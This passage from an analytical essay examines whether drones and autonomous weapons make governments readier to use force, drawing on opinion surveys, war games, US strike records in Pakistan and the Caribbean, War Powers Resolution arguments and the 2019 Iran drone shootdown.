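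In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke varied three details in a story about a planned drone strike: whether the planners were confident of sparing civilians or unsure who would die, whether the insurgents threatened the United States or only Yemen, and whether the strike broke international law, might have broken it, or was described without mention of the law. Doubt about who would die reduced support more than the lack of a direct threat to Americans did. A clear breach of the law also reduced support, but a possible breach had no consistent effect. Experts usually disagree about the law in real disputes over drone strikes, so legal arguments probably persuade fewer people than this experiment might suggest.

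*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) reports that neither how a country uses drones nor the limits it accepts is enough on its own to explain how the public judges a strike.

These Americans were judging harm to civilians when few or none of their own soldiers were in danger. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested a much starker trade-off. They asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion, losing about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians. Nearly 60 per cent approved of the bomb. Approval hardly changed when the bomb would kill two million people, which meant 100 civilian deaths per soldier saved instead of five. Few respondents can have been weighing the numbers as Walzer's rule or the law of proportionality requires.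 The scenario is extreme and is a poor guide to attitudes about a single drone strike, but it suggests that concern for civilians weakens easily once many of a country's own soldiers are at risk.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons argue that the public's revulsion has legal weight under the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55 per cent of Americans opposed the weapons. Most of the military personnel in the sample also opposed them, and people who were unsure leaned towards caution (Carpenter, 2016, *How not to measure the public conscience*). Surveys by the polling firm Ipsos for Human Rights Watch found about 61 per cent opposed across many countries.

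These surveys asked about the weapons in general, with little context. Horowitz (2016) added context in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* and found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American forces, and more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups might do so. Carpenter objected that this was a poor way to measure conscience. Her objection has some force, since people can hold a moral view and still abandon it under pressure. But answers given under pressure matter more for the threshold claim, because governments argue for a weapon by saying that it will save soldiers.

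Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested the other common argument, that the machine will make fewer mistakes. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed force fighting the jihadist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Its commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and respondents chose whether he should send a remotely piloted drone or one that would choose its own target. Some had first read a comparison of the two drones' risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, and others had read nothing about that risk. The first share in the table is the published figure, and the others are rough estimates from the published odds ratios.

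| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Prefer the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 7% |
| The same for both drones | about 13% |
| Slightly higher for the remotely piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remotely piloted drone | about 66% |

When respondents were told that the autonomous drone was slightly safer for civilians, the share choosing it rose from a tiny minority to a majority, and a bigger advantage added almost nothing. Without such information, people assume the autonomous drone is less safe. In a separate survey, 300 Americans guessed that it would have a 55 per cent risk of misidentifying its target, against 37 per cent for the remotely piloted one. Moral objections proved weaker than the early polls suggested. People who cared more about human dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many of them accepted it when told it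 was slightly safer for civilians. Telling respondents that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no difference.

Neither drone put soldiers in danger, so the experiment doesn't bear on soldiers' safety. Respondents had to choose one of the two weapons and could not call off the strike, so their answers can't show whether better machines would lead people to support more strikes. The answers do suggest that a government could overcome public resistance by stating a lower error rate, which voters usually couldn't verify.

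Rosendorf, Smetana, Anja Dahlmann and colleagues later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, described in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Information about the risk of mistakes moved opinion in similar ways in all four countries, and support for the weapons was highest in China. It made no difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, which weakens the suspicion that people in earlier experiments were so easily swayed only because the enemy was a terrorist group.

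Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). The survey did not include an experiment. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention had the lowest average rating in every country, but that average was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. The system in the question was defensive, and an offensive one would probably have scored lower.

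People who thought AI good for society were much more favourable to its military uses, as were people who thought war sometimes necessary. If voters who like autonomous weapons are already readier to fight, their views may explain why a country both has the weapons and fights often, which makes it harder to tell whether the weapons lead to more fighting. The survey also leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have far more reason to have thought about military AI.

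### When nobody is aboard the aircraft

An uncrewed weapon can also be the target of an attack, and then its lack of a crew may help to keep the peace. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines whether a government sends an aircraft into danger, whether its rival shoots the aircraft down, and how the first government responds. CNAS put scenarios of this kind to experts and members of the public in 2016.

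The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used war games to study how governments respond to losing an aircraft. Teams of military and national-security professionals played a government's advisers in an invented crisis and had to agree on what to do. The crises were nearly identical, but some teams lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone. Teams that had lost a drone were less inclined to retaliate with force, a pattern Lin-Greenberg calls "remote-controlled restraint". With no dead pilot to avenge or captured one to rescue, a team could protest, impose sanctions or send another drone.

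War games come closer to real decisions than surveys do, because the players are professionals who must persuade each other and deal with the other side's response. But each team produces only one decision, so a few games yield few results, and one forceful player can sway a team. Players also don't face voters or a dead pilot's family. Since much of the pressure to retaliate after a death comes from outside the group making the decision, the games may understate how differently states respond to losing a crew and losing a machine.

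Restraint after a shootdown could coexist with a greater willingness to start trouble. The figures below are invented.

| | Flights near the rival's territory | Share shot down | Shootdowns | Share answered with force | Armed reprisals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 20 | 5% | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Drones, same number of flights | 20 | 5% | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Drones, more flights, and a bolder rival | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 1 |

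If nothing else changes, drones cut the number of reprisals from 60 to 10. But a government that risks no pilots may fly more often, and a rival that expects no reprisal may shoot more often. If both increase enough, there are more reprisals than before, even though each shootdown is still far less likely to lead to one. People living near the rival's missile batteries, an obvious target for reprisals, would be safer in the second row and in more danger in the third. Lin-Greenberg's games support a drop in reprisals but don't establish its size, and they provide much less evidence about how often governments would fly.

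Lin-Greenberg's teams had time to decide that losing a drone did not justify a war. People would not have that time if a navy programmed its ships to return fire at once. In a 2020 war game at RAND, an American research organisation, players commanded forces with many autonomous systems in a crisis in East Asia. The speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also switched their systems to more or less autonomous settings to signal how determined they were. The RAND researchers judged that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, partly because an attack on them would kill people.

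## Whether governments use force more often when their soldiers are safe

The United States has been firing missiles from drones since 2001. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) reports that 40 states had used drones in conflicts by 2023, up from 16 in 2018. Researchers can therefore compare what players do in war games with what leaders have done. Nearly all of this evidence concerns remotely piloted drones, and some concerns crewed aircraft. Autonomous weapons have attacked people too rarely, if at all, for anyone to measure how often governments use them.

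Theory mostly supports the claim that governments use force more often when their soldiers are safe. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke 2019) starts from the standard bargaining account of war. Fighting is wasteful, so two enemies would both do better to agree before the war to the deal they will eventually reach anyway. They fight when they disagree about how strong each side is or how much it cares about the outcome. The prospect of soldiers' deaths gives governments a reason to keep negotiating, and a government that accepts such deaths shows that it cares. Losing machines is a much weaker reason to negotiate and a much weaker sign of caring. Gartzke therefore expects governments with robots to fight more often and settle less by fighting, and expects enemies who can no longer reach soldiers to attack civilians instead.

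### Which states buy armed drones

Comparing states that own armed drones with states that don't can mislead, because states with territorial disputes or terrorism at home are more likely to want drones. Suppose ten states that buy drones get into 12 armed disputes over the next decade, while ten states without them get into four. Drones would seem to triple the number of disputes, but if the buyers had been in 11 disputes in the decade before, the drones changed almost nothing. Comparing each state with its own past accounts for those earlier disputes, but it can still mislead when a government buys drones because it is planning a war.

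Non-democracies became more likely to acquire armed drones from 2011, when China began exporting them. If autocrats worry less than democratic leaders about their soldiers' deaths, many of the new owners are governments whose decisions to use force depend least on whether their soldiers are safe.

Few researchers have tested this across countries. *The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung, 2024), a master's thesis at Duke University, compared small states with and without combat drones from 2000 to 2020, using a database of international crises and another of armed conflicts. It controlled for type of government, size of economy, military strength and alliances. Hung expected drones to reduce conflict by deterring attackers, but also considered that they might embolden their owners. The thesis found no direct link between having combat drones and conflict. This is only weak evidence that drones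 have no effect, because few small states had them for most of the period. The thesis also did not test whether drones make strong states more likely to attack weak ones, which is the main subject of the threshold claim.

The best-known sceptics are the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, who argued in 2016 that drones, like other aircraft, cannot take or hold territory. According to CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, they also thought that few countries could field anything like the American Reaper, which has a range of more than 1,000 miles and depends on an advanced communications network. They suggested that drones might calm some border disputes, because each side could see that the other was not massing troops for a surprise attack. These are good reasons to doubt that drones will lead to wars of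 conquest, but they have much less bearing on small strikes against people who cannot shoot back.

In its 2020 war against Armenia, Azerbaijan used Turkish drones to destroy about $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment and won back territory it had lost in the 1990s. Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* argues that cheap drones tempt governments to reopen frozen conflicts like this one. But about 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died in six weeks, so if drones made Azerbaijan more willing to fight, they probably did so by improving its chances of winning rather than by keeping its soldiers safe.

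Interference in other countries' civil wars better fits the claim that governments use force more often when their soldiers are safe. Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones make such interference politically easier because the outside power risks no casualties. China was unwilling to commit troops in Myanmar but supplied the junta with drones. In Sudan, Iran and Egypt provided drones to the army, while the United Arab Emirates provided them to the paramilitaries. Nobody has tested the argument statistically, and foreign powers supplied rifles and missiles to sides in civil wars long before drones existed. Rwanda, another of the examples, flew drones in support of rebels in eastern Congo, but UN experts found that it had also sent thousands of soldiers there, so the drones did not replace troops.

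### American strikes year by year

The United States has the longest record of any government using a weapon that puts no crew in danger. These are the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's yearly counts of drone strikes in Pakistan.

| Year | Strikes | Year | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1 | 2011 | 75 |
| 2005 | 3 | 2012 | 50 |
| 2006 | 2 | 2013 | 27 |
| 2007 | 5 | 2014 | 25 |
| 2008 | 38 | 2015 | 13 |
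| 2009 | 54 | 2016 | 3 |
| 2010 | 128 | | |

The official total for all countries outside war zones was 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015, or about 68 a year. As strikes in Pakistan declined, strikes elsewhere increased. After President Trump loosened the rules for Yemen and Somalia in 2017, the US military reported more than 120 strikes in Yemen that year. In Somalia it reported 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. These military figures include strikes by crewed aircraft as well as drones.

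Drone operators were as safe in 2004 as in 2010 and 2016, so their safety cannot explain why the number of strikes in Pakistan rose from 1 to 128 and then fell to 3. Changes in the rules, the number of available targets and relations with Pakistan seem to have caused the rise and fall. Safety may still have been necessary for a campaign as large as the one in 2010, since it is hard to imagine any president sending pilots or commandos into Pakistan 128 times in one year.

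American commandos raided the Pakistani border village of Angur Ada in September 2008. Pakistan protested furiously, and the raids stopped, while drone strikes became more frequent. Drones replaced raids in that sense, but most of the strikes were probably additional to any raids the United States would have carried out. The strikes do not seem to have spared Pakistanis a ground war. In 2014 Pakistan's army launched an offensive in North Waziristan, the district that American drones had hit most often, and about a million people fled.

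Drones are also a better way to hunt individuals, and some of the increase in strikes comes from that rather than from the crews' safety. This advantage would have been attractive even with a pilot aboard. A cruise missile takes hours to reach a distant target, and a person may have left by then, while a drone can wait overhead and fire within seconds. In 1998 President Clinton attacked al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, which also put no Americans in danger, but the strikes lasted one day and no campaign followed.

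Crew shortages also limited drone campaigns. Every drone needs a crew on the ground, and in 2015 the US Air Force planned to cut its daily drone patrols from 65 to 60 because its crews were exhausted. Such shortages would limit campaigns much less if one person could supervise dozens of autonomous aircraft.

### The argument that safe strikes are not "hostilities"

In the United States, soldiers' safety has become part of a legal argument about who may decide to use force. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. NATO began bombing Libya in March 2011, and the American part of the campaign passed the 60-day limit in May without authorisation.

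The White House told Congress in June that the operation in Libya did not amount to hostilities. According to E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox*, the White House reasoned in its report that there was no sustained fighting, no American ground troops were involved, and there were no "US casualties or a serious threat thereof". Most of the aircraft had crews, so the argument did not depend on drones. Besides the safety of American forces, the administration's lawyers relied on the mission's limited aims, the limited force it used and the low risk of escalation. President Obama overruled senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department who had advised him that the campaign did count as hostilities.

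In 2025 the Trump administration made a simpler version of the argument. On 2 September, American forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, that they said were carrying drugs. As the 60 days ran out, T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes did not meet the definition of hostilities (Lyngaas, in *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn’t need its approval for military strikes*). A senior official said the strikes came largely from drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*). Even on its broadest reading, the official added, the law applied to placing American servicemembers "in harm's way".

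The administration's argument was therefore much the same as that of Obama's lawyers, as reported, but it relied far more heavily on distance. On that reading, a war fought entirely with machines might never start the 60-day clock, however many people the machines killed.

The narrow reading dates back to at least 1975, when a letter from the executive branch defined hostilities as situations in which American forces were exchanging fire with enemy units. But Just Security points out that administrations of both parties routinely treated air strikes as hostilities even when no American was in danger. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobby group, gives Clinton's 1998 strikes as an example. It adds that in 2020 Congress passed a resolution describing the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani as hostilities.

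By 30 November 2026 the United States had disclosed 73 boat strikes, which had killed at least 246 people according to the Associated Press and 249 according to UPI (Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026)). That is about five strikes a month, with an average of more than three deaths per strike. The pace has slowed, with only four strikes in the ten weeks after 20 September, when CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026) counted 69 strikes and 231 deaths. The Pentagon acknowledges no civilians among the dead, while Turse's *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People in Ongoing Spree* (2025) counts them all as civilians.

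These strikes are stronger evidence for the threshold claim than anything in Pakistan, because it is fairly clear what the United States did before. The Coast Guard stopped suspected boats, shooting out their engines if necessary, and arrested the crews. This put its boarding parties in some danger and killed very few people. The administration has told Congress that the country is in an armed conflict with the drug cartels, which is a legal requirement for killing their members as enemy fighters, but it also says the strikes don't need a vote in Congress. Paul Kahn argues that force without mutual danger should become policing. Here almost the opposite happened, as military force replaced policing.

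The effect of the legal argument itself is harder to judge. In June 2011 the House of Representatives refused to authorise the Libya campaign and, on the same day, refused to cut off most of its funding. In October 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to stop the boat strikes by 51 votes to 48. Congress could have ended either campaign if enough members had wanted to. The argument let them avoid a vote to continue, which they would have found more awkward if Americans had been dying.

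### The drone that Iran shot down in 2019

Weapons that keep soldiers out of danger can also give a government a reason to hold back. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes in response but called them off that evening. He said he had learned that about 150 people would die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He had also said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. The United States responded with sanctions and a cyberattack instead.

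Iran seems to have drawn the same distinction. One of its commanders said that his forces had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American patrol aircraft flying nearby with 35 people aboard. If so, the drone's lack of a crew made Iran more willing to shoot it down and made its loss easier to forgive.

Six months later a rocket attack killed an American contractor at a base in Iraq. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it, killing at least 25 people. The militia's supporters then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and on 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Soleimani. Facing the same opponent in June, Trump had called off a strike over the loss of an expensive drone, but he ordered two strikes after one American died. The cases differed in other ways, since tension had been building for months and the embassy attack was serious in itself. Trump's stated motives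 in June may also not have been his real ones. But the contrast fits the war games in which professionals retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crew.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, who ran those games, combined them with surveys, archives and historical cases in his book *The Remote Revolution*. According to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025), he concludes that leaders will use military force in more situations when they have drones, but that the confrontations so far have not necessarily escalated. In his words, drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Russia has often flown drones into NATO countries, which usually try to shoot them down, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot.

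Lin-Greenberg also considers the Soviet Union's capture of the American pilot Gary Powers in 1960, which wrecked a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. He thinks that if Powers's plane had been a drone, both governments would probably have kept quiet and met as planned. This is plausible but can't be checked.

If Lin-Greenberg is right, both sides of the argument about the threshold for using force are partly right, since governments use force more often but each use is less likely to grow into a war. He does not claim that drones prevent war, and he warns of a moral hazard in which leaders who think drones are low-risk get into more confrontations. His best examples of restraint are cases in which a state lost a drone. When a drone kills somebody important, the other side has little reason to hold back just because nobody was aboard the drone.

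### When the danger comes back

Five days after an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq. More than 100 American soldiers suffered brain injuries, though none died. That night an Iranian air defence crew, on alert for an American counterattack, mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. Most were Iranians or Canadians of Iranian origin.

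Gartzke's theory predicts that an enemy without ballistic missiles has to look for softer targets. Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh tested part of the theory on the American strikes in Pakistan in *The drawbacks of drones* (2022). They found that drone strikes in the tribal areas were associated with later terrorist attacks in Pakistan's cities. Insurgents could not reach the operators, but they could still show their supporters that they were fighting back.

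Other evidence from Pakistan seems to contradict this. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* found that in the area the American programme covered, insurgents carried out about nine to 13 fewer attacks a month, compared with about 21 a month in the year before it began. Casualties fell by 51 to 86 a month, from about 100. The damage from the strikes was too small to explain the whole decline, so the study attributes much of it to militants changing their behaviour because they expected to be hit. Both findings can be true, because militants who no longer dare to gather in a border valley may move to a city where American drones will not fire. In that case the drones partly moved the violence, and neither finding alone shows whether Pakistanis as a whole were safer.

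*Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022) covers 18 countries between 2001 and 2019. Its main method compares changes in terrorism after a country obtained armed drones with changes over the same years in countries that had not. This controls for permanent differences between countries and anything that affected them all at once. The MIT Center for International Studies summarises what appears to be the same research, giving an estimate of six fewer attacks and 31 fewer deaths a year, or 35 and 75 per cent. Those percentages imply that the countries would otherwise have had roughly 17 attacks and 41 deaths a year. The size of the effect depended on the model.

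The selection problem also affects this study. If governments buy drones when terrorism is at its worst, attacks will tend to fall afterwards whatever the drones do. The study does make it hard to believe that armed drones generally provoke more terrorism than they prevent, at least inside the countries that own them. But because it measured effects on the owners, it can't show whether American drones in Pakistan provoked the attacks that killed Pakistanis in the cities.

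The drone strikes in Pakistan occasionally led to attacks on Americans as well. In December 2009 a suicide bomber killed seven CIA officers and contractors at a base in Khost, eastern Afghanistan, that helped find targets for the strikes. He had recorded a video calling the attack revenge for a Pakistani Taliban leader whom a drone had killed that August. The following May, Faisal Shahzad left a car bomb in Times Square in New York, but it failed to explode. When he pleaded guilty that June, he cited the drone strikes among his reasons.

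Cheap drones now give militias a way to hit soldiers directly. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed militia flew one into Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed three soldiers as they slept. Within a week, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response.
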